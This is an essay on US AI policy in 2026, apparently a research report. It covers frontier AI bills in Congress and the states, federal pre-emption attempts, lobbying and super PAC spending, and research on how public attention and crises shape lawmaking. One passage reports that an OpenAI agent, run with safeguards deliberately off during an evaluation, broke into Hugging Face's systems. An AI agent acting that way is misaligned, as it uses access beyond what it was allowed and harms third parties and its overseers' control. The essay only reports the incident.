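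A president can act this quickly because one person decides and the legal power already exists. A bill has to pass a committee and both chambers, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. At each stage, opponents can wait for public attention to fade. The earlier comparison of regulators and legislatures showed the same difference in speed.

Existing powers also limit what a president can do. Congress never wrote export controls as a safety test for AI, so they don't specify what a company must do to make a model acceptable. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office reported that five Democratic senators complained in August of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. Their complaint is partisan, but understandable given the withdrawal and return of Anthropic's models within three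 weeks. A president can also revoke a predecessor's orders, as Trump did with Biden's reporting duty.

### Bills in Congress since the summer of 2026

Members of Congress already had proposals when the incidents of 2026 began. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Senate bill from autumn 2025 under which a federal body would have tested advanced models. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it would have required large developers to plan for risks and report critical incidents, and would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models. Trahan wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her to support the bill, according to LawAI, a legal research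 group.

That draft met opposition over its treatment of the states. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". By 22 July the two sponsors had a new bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office, closely follows the state laws in defining catastrophic risk and uses the same thresholds for harm as California's.

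On 16 July, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI said that one of its agents was responsible. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during an evaluation. Illinois would probably not have required a report of the break-in. Under its law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer can also count, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The June draft in Congress might have required a report. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition did not require actual harm.

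Two bills followed that week, but their dates alone could make the news seem more influential than it was. Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI accepted responsibility. The bill was part of a longer agenda that his office published that day, so he had probably been preparing it for some time. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. The origin of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is clearer, because Representative Whitesides's office calls it a direct response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help make it possible to slow the automation of AI research.

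The Senate came closest to a deal in September, when Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill with the majority leader, John Thune. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. It also quoted OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane: "The AI policy window is open, for now." Lehane urged Congress to prefer action to "policy perfection", roughly as Kingdon expected policy entrepreneurs to do.

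The negotiators considered a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). This revived the central idea of SB 1047, two years after Newsom's veto. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators to set binding standards and require independent audits, but to leave states free to go further.

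The talks had stopped by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. The bill went from imminent to stalled in 19 days, while attention to AI was probably still rising. Grube (2026), in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, reports that around the end of the month Warner and two other Democrats tried to force a vote on a different bill, which would have created an AI safety board and required companies to share new models with the government before release.

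Stronger proposals appeared after the election. None of the following has become law as of 5 December 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Draft for discussion | Government testers inside companies; binding standards; power to block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Pending | Approval before any release |
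| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Pending | Independent evaluation; power to block a model; no binding federal safety standards |
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner (Democrat) | Pending | Mandatory testing before deployment; voluntary incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Pending | A means of shutting models down |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides (Democrat) and others | Pending | Federal monitoring of AI that develops AI |
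| Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Cruz (Republican), Klobuchar (Democrat) | Talks stalled in September; no public text | Duty of care; power to block a model |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three. It would let a federal body limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. They also note that none of the three would override stronger state laws, as the June draft would have done. So federal proposals became much stricter within six months of heavy news about AI. But this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse, though members can reintroduce it.

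California has passed no frontier law in response to the autumn's news, and it has had little opportunity to do so. Its legislature finished the 2026 session at the end of August with the batch of AI bills described earlier, after the Hugging Face break-in but before Coxon's resignation. No bills are pending now, because unfinished ones died on 30 November and the new legislature first meets on 7 December. The state's most prominent action on AI in those months came from an agency, which banned Waymo's cars from freeways.

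### How a shared concern becomes a party issue

American politicians did not divide by party over AI at first. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied 2019 to 2022 using a survey of 129 state legislators and the records of four laws. In the survey, 65 per cent preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. About three quarters of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

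The survey is weaker evidence of agreement between the parties than it looks. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited took part, roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, the parties would have to differ by about 17 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily miss a moderate divide.

The gap between the parties appeared in questions about methods, where 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans chose formal regulation. The paper identifies four possible triggers for a party split: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the subject becomes attached to.

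Legislators can avoid a split by dropping the disputed part of a bill, as they did in Idaho. A 2019 bill on software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents disputed that bias was a problem, the Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a duty to open the software to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously. The bail industry also helped the bill pass, because the software threatened the industry's business.

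In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race. The paper suggests that the earlier agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted a light rule to head off a heavier one and Democrats accepted it in the hope that it would lead to one.

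Jacobson and colleagues did not measure public attention, so they can't show whether it speeds up partisan division. Their four cases don't suggest that it does. Coverage of AI in American daily newspapers peaked in 2019, the year of the two most bipartisan laws. Colorado's party-line vote on AI in insurance pricing came in 2021, probably during a lull. The state's 2022 law on facial recognition won more Republican votes, although it was stricter. Academics dominated the witness list for that bill, whereas insurers and civil rights groups had fought over the insurance bill. However, the study covers only bills that passed, and partisan division may have stopped others.

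Judging by the frontier laws, agreement between the parties seems to depend more on the policy tool than on the amount of attention. In 2026, after years of heavy coverage of AI, the Illinois House voted unanimously for disclosure and audits. Talks in the US Senate broke down over a bill that could have blocked the release of models. Attention may therefore divide the parties indirectly, by encouraging legislators to propose stronger tools. Attention also attracts money. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that one industry-backed campaign group had raised over $100 million to oppose state AI rules and support friendly candidates. The study predicted that lobbying would become more coordinated like this, and later federal attempts to block state laws gave the parties another source of conflict.

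Some Republicans support strong rules, though. In May 2026, 62 conservative figures asked the White House for mandatory testing and government approval of frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and the strictest of December's proposals has a Republican co-sponsor. By contrast, Obernolte led the FRONTIER Act with Trahan in July but has not put his name to the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

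## What happens to AI rules when public attention falls?

Members of Congress proposed stronger AI rules in 2026, while AI was constantly in the news. But much of the work on a rule happens when few people are watching. Officials write guidance, legislators amend laws they have passed, and companies ask for delays and exemptions. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business gets its way most easily when public attention is low.

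In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) drew his main evidence from the law on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Takeovers can lead to layoffs, but voters rarely follow the rules that govern them, so parties and legislatures mostly leave the subject alone. Culpepper found that organised managers then get to make the rules. He traced their influence to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. The chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* says that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

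Legislators seem likely to defer to business in this way on AI, since few of them can check what a company tells them about its own models. But business can also win when the public is paying attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, recalls that Swiss voters went against a united business lobby on executive pay and immigration but sided with it on an inheritance tax, which business associations had said would kill small and medium-sized firms.

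### The case for quiet periods

Someone who wants careful AI rules might still prefer a lull. Specialists have time to test and rewrite a draft, a process Kingdon called softening, and parties gain less from fighting over a subject voters are ignoring. Some evidence fits this view. Academics dominated the witness list for Colorado's facial recognition law, which split the parties less than the state's insurance law had. The EU's Council added general-purpose AI to the AI Act during the probable lull before ChatGPT.

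In both views, specialists gain influence when public attention falls, but the views differ on whose interests the specialists serve. Culpepper argues that leaving a subject to expert committees favours business, because firms appoint many of the members and some members are managers themselves. He accepts that other groups benefit too, such as Danish unions, which are organised well enough to make quiet deals of their own.

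There is also some evidence that publicity makes legislators less partisan. A 2010 study by James Snyder and David Strömberg found that members of Congress voted less along party lines where local newspapers covered them more. Strömberg later suggested that this happened because better-informed voters elected more moderate people, not because sitting members changed their behaviour. A lull of a few months between elections would leave the same people in office, so the finding is only a weak objection to passing laws while public attention is low.

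### Votes cast while the news is elsewhere

It is hard to test whether attention restrains lobbyists, because journalists cover a bill more when lobbyists are fighting over it. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2025), in *Pandering in the Shadows*, avoided this problem by using natural disasters. A tornado has nothing to do with a banking bill, but it takes up news time that politics would otherwise fill.

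*Under the cover of disaster* (American Economic Association, 2025) examined how often members of the US House of Representatives voted with the interest groups that had given them the most money. Members did so about 80 per cent of the time in the three days before a disaster and about 86 per cent in the three days from its start. The rate then returned to normal.

An earlier version of the study, *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (2018), sets out the method. It covers 1,525 bills and 200 disasters in the United States from 2005 onwards. Leaving out controls, the model is

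V = βM + γ(M × D)

V is whether a member votes with the biggest donors, M is the money from those donors minus any from groups on the other side, and D indicates a disaster. The usual link between money and votes, β, was about 0.020. The extra link, γ, was about 0.035 on the day of the disaster and 0.025 the day after, so the total link more than doubled on both days. The link also grew among members from states the disaster had not hit.

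Groups give to politicians who already agree with them, so none of this proves that donations change how politicians vote. A distracted public may simply leave members freer to vote as they like. The distraction was also small, with evening newscasts cutting about 0.6 minutes from their usual nine or so minutes of politics.

A six-point shift in the share of members who side with their main donors changes fewer results than one might expect. If all 435 members vote on a bill that the main donors of 300 support and the main donors of 135 oppose, the bill gets 240 + 27 = 267 votes when 80 per cent of members side with their donors, and 258 + 19 = 277 when 86 per cent do. Twenty-six members switch, but the bill gains only ten votes because 18 switch to supporting it and eight to opposing it.

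Voters may want the same thing as donors, so a legislator who sides with donors isn't necessarily betraying voters. Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, therefore estimated what each district wanted by looking at which groups its individual political donors had ties to. On a renewable-energy bill, for instance, they compared local donors from alternative energy firms and environmental groups with donors from traditional energy producers.

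The data cover 666 roll-call votes between 2005 and 2018. An additional $11,000 or so (one standard deviation) from groups opposed to a district's position was associated with an increase of 8.3 percentage points in votes against the district. When a disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting filled the news, the increase was 20.8 points. The estimates of district opinion are based on political donors, who are few and fairly rich and may not represent their neighbours, but the estimates correlate strongly with California ballot results and election surveys.

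The two teams used nearly the same data on donors and bills, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. They disagree about who takes advantage of the distraction. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign that House leaders rushed sensitive bills to a vote after a disaster. Balles and colleagues found that leaders did, but only under divided government, when different parties controlled different branches.

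Presidents have more control over timing, because they choose the day they sign an executive order. In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, Djourelova and Durante (2019) compared 1,647 orders signed between 1979 and 2016 with the number of minutes the evening news spent on its top three stories each day. When those stories took five more minutes in total, the president was 2.3 percentage points more likely to have signed an order the day before, against a usual chance of 10 per cent.

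Presidents were more likely to act the day before big news only under divided government, and only when the news was predictable, such as sports and campaign events. Earthquakes and terrorist attacks made no difference, which suggests that presidents planned the timing. The next day's news matters to a president because it includes more reactions from Congress than same-day news does, and a hostile Congress mostly responds with criticism.

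President Trump signed his AI orders of 2025 and 2026 while Republicans held both chambers, so the study gives no reason to expect he hid them behind other news. According to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), that will change in January 2027, when Democrats take over both.

### From days to months

All three studies concern distractions that last for days, whereas a lull in attention to AI lasts for months. A lull could have a larger effect, because six months is long enough for lobbyists to get a text rewritten or a deadline moved, while in three days a member can do little more than change a vote on an existing text. The effect could also be smaller, because opponents have more time to notice the changes.

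A disaster also pushes most other politics out of the news, but when only AI drops out of the headlines, legislators remain under scrutiny on everything else. An opponent can still use their vote on AI in an advertisement. The interest groups in the data on Congress include unions and environmental organisations as well as companies, so the results apply only partly to Culpepper's claim about business. The studies make it plausible that AI companies gain from a lull, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

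### Who speaks to Congress about AI

Stanford HAI sorted the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI by where they came from. Each Congress lasts two years, but the figures for the latest one cover only 2025.

| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other, including non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
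| 117th (2021–22) | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
| 119th (2025) | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Industry's share of AI witnesses rose by nine percentage points in the 117th Congress, which mostly coincided with the probable lull, and then did not change in the two years after ChatGPT's release. This is what we would expect from Culpepper's argument. But Congress heard only 18 AI witnesses in 2022, so two or three invitations could change the share considerably. The share jumped to 37 per cent in 2025, a year not classified as a surge or a lull.

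The other columns are evidence against the idea that experts take over when excitement fades. The combined share of witnesses who were academics or government officials fell from 61 per cent to 25 per cent, while industry's share rose by 24 points and that of non-profits and others rose by 12. However, hearings are the most public part of a legislature's work, so they are a poor measure of quiet influence by any group.

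*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists working on AI issues | 1,311 | 1,269 | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 10% | 11% | 17% | 24% | 26% |
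| Organisations they worked for | 315 | 283 | 304 | 594 | 821 | 1,024 |

Lobbying stayed flat through the probable lull in public attention and rose sharply in the year after ChatGPT's release. Companies may not have needed to lobby more during the lull, since Congress was not about to regulate them. In 2025, companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the working relationships between lobbyists and clients.

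Counts of organisations lobbying on AI depend on the search terms. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found 774 organisations with AI lobbyists in 2025, rather than the 1,024 in another count, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. OpenSecrets found the same sharp turn in 2023. Some earlier growth came from companies that had started calling their existing analytics and automation "artificial intelligence".

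Lobbying spending kept rising in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Not all of this money is spent opposing regulation, because some companies want more oversight.

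Lobbying on AI has grown along with public attention, and nobody yet knows whether it would shrink in a lull. If it didn't, companies would have far more lobbyists than they had in the last quiet period. Downs expected institutions to outlive the attention that created them, and the same may be true of lobbying operations.

### Campaign money in a noisy year

The 2026 elections showed how the AI industry could use money to influence politics while the public was paying attention. Most of the money went through two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, backed by OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

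The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent more than $21 million of that on Alex Bores, a House candidate in New York who had co-written the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed Bores, and Public First spent more to support him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. Observers told Sledge this was a response to public anger about AI. The most they spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that spending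 totalled $79 million across 68 seats and that most Republicans who received money from either network lost.

The networks' retreat from close races is better evidence than the election results that public attention outweighs money, as Culpepper would predict, because the networks chose to retreat before anyone had voted in the general election. The results are harder to interpret because Republicans did badly in general, AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to Smith, and the industry was paying for both sides of the argument.

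### The moratorium that the Senate removed

Pre-emption means a national law or order overrides or blocks state laws. AI companies have wanted it for years, since it would replace fifty sets of rules with one, or with none. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill that contained President Trump's tax cuts. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

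Senate rules let a budget bill pass by a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore made the moratorium on state AI laws a condition of receiving federal broadband money. In late June, Cruz agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the moratorium to five years and add exceptions. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

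Publicity may be one reason the moratorium was defeated. It passed the House when at least one member hadn't noticed it, and failed after six weeks in which newspapers, campaigners and state officials drew attention to it. This sequence fits Culpepper's argument.

Other causes look at least as strong. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the moratorium before the House voted. They were defending their own powers, which they had reason to do with or without press coverage. Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law that restricts AI copies of musicians' voices, and she thought the compromise would weaken it. Republican leaders could lose only three of their senators' votes and wanted the bill signed by 4 July, so they had little reason to risk it for one disputed provision.

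The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it, because the deal had already collapsed and Cruz voted for removal too. The available data don't classify mid-2025 as a surge or a lull in public attention to AI, so general attention does little to explain the vote. Publicity probably mattered mostly by alerting governors, attorneys general and campaigners who already had the means to object. There is less reason to think ordinary voters followed the moratorium closely enough to frighten senators.

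The moratorium failed despite the industry's lobbying. Pre-emption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that total spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million that year.

### Later attempts at pre-emption

Cruz said in September 2025 that the idea was "not at all dead". Late that year, House Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December. Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. The table lists the attempts from then on, mostly as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes them.

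| Date | Attempt | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Blocks most AI regulation for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits against state AI laws; loss of some broadband money | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Asks Congress for a light national standard | No law |
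| June 2026 | Draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan | Blocks laws on developing AI models for three years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Treats laws like Colorado's AI Act as overridden where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Blocks new duties on developers in three areas | Under revision |
| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Overrides only weaker state laws | Pending |

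The order and the proposed statement don't themselves repeal any state law. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override states. But threats can lead states to change their laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

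In Congress, each pre-emption proposal since the moratorium has been narrower. House Democrats still rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act then limited pre-emption to state rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It left alone state rules on deployers and users of AI, the protection of minors and states' own purchases.

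Attention to AI was growing during these months, so the retreat fits Culpepper's argument. The Senate vote count would also explain it, because Republicans need Democratic votes to pass most bills outside the budget procedure, and many Democrats want to keep the state laws.

Few of these attempts seem to have been timed for a lull. Their sponsors relied more on procedure, either putting pre-emption into large bills that Congress had to pass anyway or bypassing Congress. Members of both parties use must-pass bills for all sorts of subjects, so this does not prove that anyone wanted to avoid scrutiny. But it does mean that a provision can get little attention even in a month when the public is following AI closely. The same could be said of the EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules, which it made through a long technical amendment that few voters are likely to have read.

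Trahan's revised bill would make the dispute even less visible. If federal law overrides only weaker state laws, someone has to decide in each case whether a state law protects people more than the federal one does. That judgement is technical, and companies will care about it long after most of the public has stopped following the issue.

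## Do laws passed soon after a shock turn out worse in other fields?

Business seems to gain influence over rules when public attention falls, but laws passed during an outcry may still be bad. Critics say legislators write them too quickly and with too little information. AI laws are mostly too recent to test this, but researchers have studied laws passed after oil spills, bank failures, storms and dog attacks. In these fields, shocks lead to laws less reliably than people tend to assume. Laws passed in crises are often longer and stricter than others, but there is little evidence on whether they work worse.

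### Do shocks lead to laws at all?

A crisis does not always lead to regulation, which can also come without one. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced no significant regulatory change in the United States. They contrast these crises with the American acid rain programme of 1990, which did not follow a crisis.

Disasters can even be followed by less support for new rules. Kahn's *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (2007) examined 380 votes on environmental bills in the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen of the votes concerned one of five disasters: the toxic waste at Love Canal, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Allowing for differences between years, the same members were on average 5.4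 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on these bills than on other environmental bills.

The most likely explanation is that environmentalists asked for more after a disaster. Sponsors of disaster bills had taken the environmental side in about 73 per cent of their votes, compared with 57 per cent for sponsors of other bills. In the votes up to 1998, accounting for the sponsor's record reduced the gap from 3.3 points to 0.7, which could easily be chance. Something similar may have happened in the US Congress in 2026, when members responded to AI incidents with stricter proposals that did not pass.

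Members who received no campaign money from corporations were also 5.7 points more likely to take the environmental side on a disaster bill. Each additional ten percentage points in the corporate share of a member's contributions lowered that likelihood by 7.5 points.

However, Kahn's method probably misses some of the laws that disasters helped to pass. He takes his votes from the scorecards of the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that normally leaves out near-unanimous votes. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the House passed a bill on liability for oil spills by 375 votes to 5. Congress had been deadlocked over such a law since 1975, so the spill seems to have got an old proposal passed, as Kingdon would expect.

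Research on climate disasters also gives mixed results. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2025), in *The Impact of Climate Disasters on Climate Action*, studied a series of severe storms that hit Western Europe in early 1990. The paper lists 16 countries, although its abstract refers to 17. In Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, the number of climate-related disasters that year was more than four standard deviations above the national average. Over the following decade, these four countries averaged 0.3 fewer laws on cutting emissions than the other twelve, a large difference given that the average across all the countries was also about 0.3.

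There are good reasons to doubt that the storms caused the effect. It disappears if the threshold for counting a country as hit is lowered to three standard deviations above its average. When policies are counted as well as laws, assuming that the storms came in 1991 or 1992 gives almost the same estimate as using the true date. Finland counted as hit because it recorded two disasters. The count of laws also looks incomplete. It includes none from the four countries before 1997, although Finland, the Netherlands and Denmark all introduced carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992.

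A later version, *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), describes the storms as an illustration rather than a test and adds a theory in which a disaster has two opposite effects. It makes voters more worried about future disasters, which increases demand for laws on emissions. But it also destroys wealth and forces the government to spend money and effort on rebuilding, which leaves less for anything else. Emissions laws become rarer when the second effect is stronger. An AI incident seldom destroys roads or factories, so the second effect probably matters less for AI.

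Galanis and colleagues also review other work that found no general effect. One study of 85 countries found that improvements in disaster policy were generally unrelated to the frequency and severity of natural hazards.

Some governments can respond to disasters even when the average response is near zero. Gazmararian and Milner (2025), in *Political Cleavages and Changing Exposure to Global Warming*, studied laws on cutting emissions in 155 countries from 1990 to 2020. They used a model of the local economic effects of warming to estimate the future damage each place faced. Only governments of the places facing the greatest damage responded to disasters by passing such laws. This would help explain a weak response in Western Europe, where projected damage is lower than in much of the world. It also suggests that the same event can lead to a law in one country but not in another, even if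 people in both hear about it on the same day.

A crisis in one field can also affect lawmaking in others. *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues, 2019) found that economic crises led to more incremental changes in social, environmental and morality policy. A recession might therefore make an ambitious AI law less likely, which would fit the finding that American states passed fewer AI policies when unemployment and inflation were high.

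### Speed, length and the pressure to act

When legislatures do act in a crisis, they tend to pass longer laws in less time. Von Laer's dissertation, *Patterns of Lawmaking*, found this pattern in 11,584 laws that the US Congress passed over more than four decades. The laws are longer because legislators want to show voters that they are dealing with the crisis, and because they add other proposals to a bill that is certain to pass. Von Laer calls the results "Christmas tree laws" because the added proposals are like ornaments hung on a tree.

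In this account, interest groups mostly react to events because the lawmaking moves too fast and covers too much for them to keep up, although some coalitions still win favours. This fits Culpepper's argument that business loses influence when the public is watching, but it fits less well with Wolfe's finding that media attention slows bills down. The account and Wolfe's finding may describe different situations. Coverage of an ordinary bill attracts objections, whereas in an emergency a legislator may fear being blamed for delay more than for a bad clause.

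A single incident can be enough to prompt new rules quickly. In May 1991, a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, England, and Parliament had passed the Dangerous Dogs Act by late July. In June 2000, two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in Hamburg, and the city issued new rules within days. Lodge and Hood compared such episodes across Western Europe in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?* (2002) and concluded that under certain political conditions a single dog bite can leave policymakers with a "forced choice", in which doing nothing is no longer an option.

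But when Lodge and Hood compared Germany and Britain more closely, they found that institutions still shaped what governments did. In Germany, the states are mainly responsible for dog control, and in 2004 the Constitutional Court struck down a federal ban on breeding certain dogs because the federal government lacked the power to impose it. Britain's Parliament faced no such limit and could apply one rule to the whole country.

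Lodge's *Risk, regulation and crisis* tested more directly whether governments do what newspapers demand, using food scandals in Denmark, Germany and the United States. Lodge sorted the arguments in the national press with a scheme from cultural theory, which separates, for example, calls for stronger authority from calls for more individual choice. In all three countries most of the arguments were "hierarchical", meaning roughly that they favoured rules, expertise and official control. Yet the three governments responded differently, which suggests that press pressure did not determine the content of regulation.

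Three countries are too few to establish a general rule, and the press may influence whether a government acts without influencing what it does. Likewise, a surge in coverage of AI could explain when a law passed but little about its quality.

### What Congress writes after a banking crisis

The most systematic comparison of crisis laws and other laws comes from American banking. According to *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), some legal scholars call the statutes that follow financial crises "bubble laws" because they think public outrage pushes legislators to act hastily. In the best-known version of this criticism, the "iron law of financial regulation", Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that Congress always responds to a financial crisis with more regulation, which then piles up because legislators rarely repeal it.

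In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, Romano (2024) tested this on 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She counted a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. She measured complexity by counting restrictive words, such as "shall" and "prohibited", and conditional words, such as "if" and "unless". For the 20 laws with available data, she also used an index of how much freedom Congress gave regulators.

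| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Important banking laws | 10 | 15 |
| Years with at least one such law | 10 of 21 | 12 of 63 |
| Restrictive words per law | 1,220 | 339 |
| Conditional words per law | 612 | 218 |
| Freedom given to regulators (higher means more) | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The second row follows from the figures in Romano's regression. Congress passed an important banking law in almost half of the crisis years but in only about a fifth of the others, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This is better evidence of clustering than her other test, which checks whether the crisis-driven laws alone are spread randomly over time. Those laws all fall within crisis periods by definition, so they could hardly be spread randomly.

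The difference in wording is less certain than its size suggests. With only ten crisis laws, one very long statute can raise the average a lot. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ran to 848 pages, according to Romano (2025) in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, while the Banking Act of 1933, also a crisis law, had 37. The word counts are totals, so a longer law scores higher even if each page is no stricter. Romano also tested only for a difference in the direction she predicted. A test for a difference in either direction would give p-values of about 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

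The definition of a crisis is also broad. With the two extra years, the savings and loan crisis, a long series of failures among American mortgage lenders, runs from 1984 to 1993. Not all the laws passed in those ten years were products of panic. Regulations also grew much more slowly during that crisis than during the other two. They grew almost as fast between 1961 and 1976 as they did around the crash of 2008, even though the earlier period had no banking crisis and Congress passed only one important banking law in it.

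None of this measures whether the laws worked. Romano accepts that a strict or complex law may be good policy, and that regulation which makes a crisis less likely can be worth its cost. In *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she looks at how crisis laws were passed. They often had no legislative hearing, and the House often considered them under rules that restricted amendments. This makes mistakes more likely, but a law's procedure doesn't determine how many mistakes it contains.

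Critics of the banks had the opposite complaint. Taub (2015), in *Regulating in the Light*, wrote that reform had moved at a "glacial pace" since 2008 and that the largest American banks were bigger than before the crisis, which suggests that even a very long law can leave the main problem in place.

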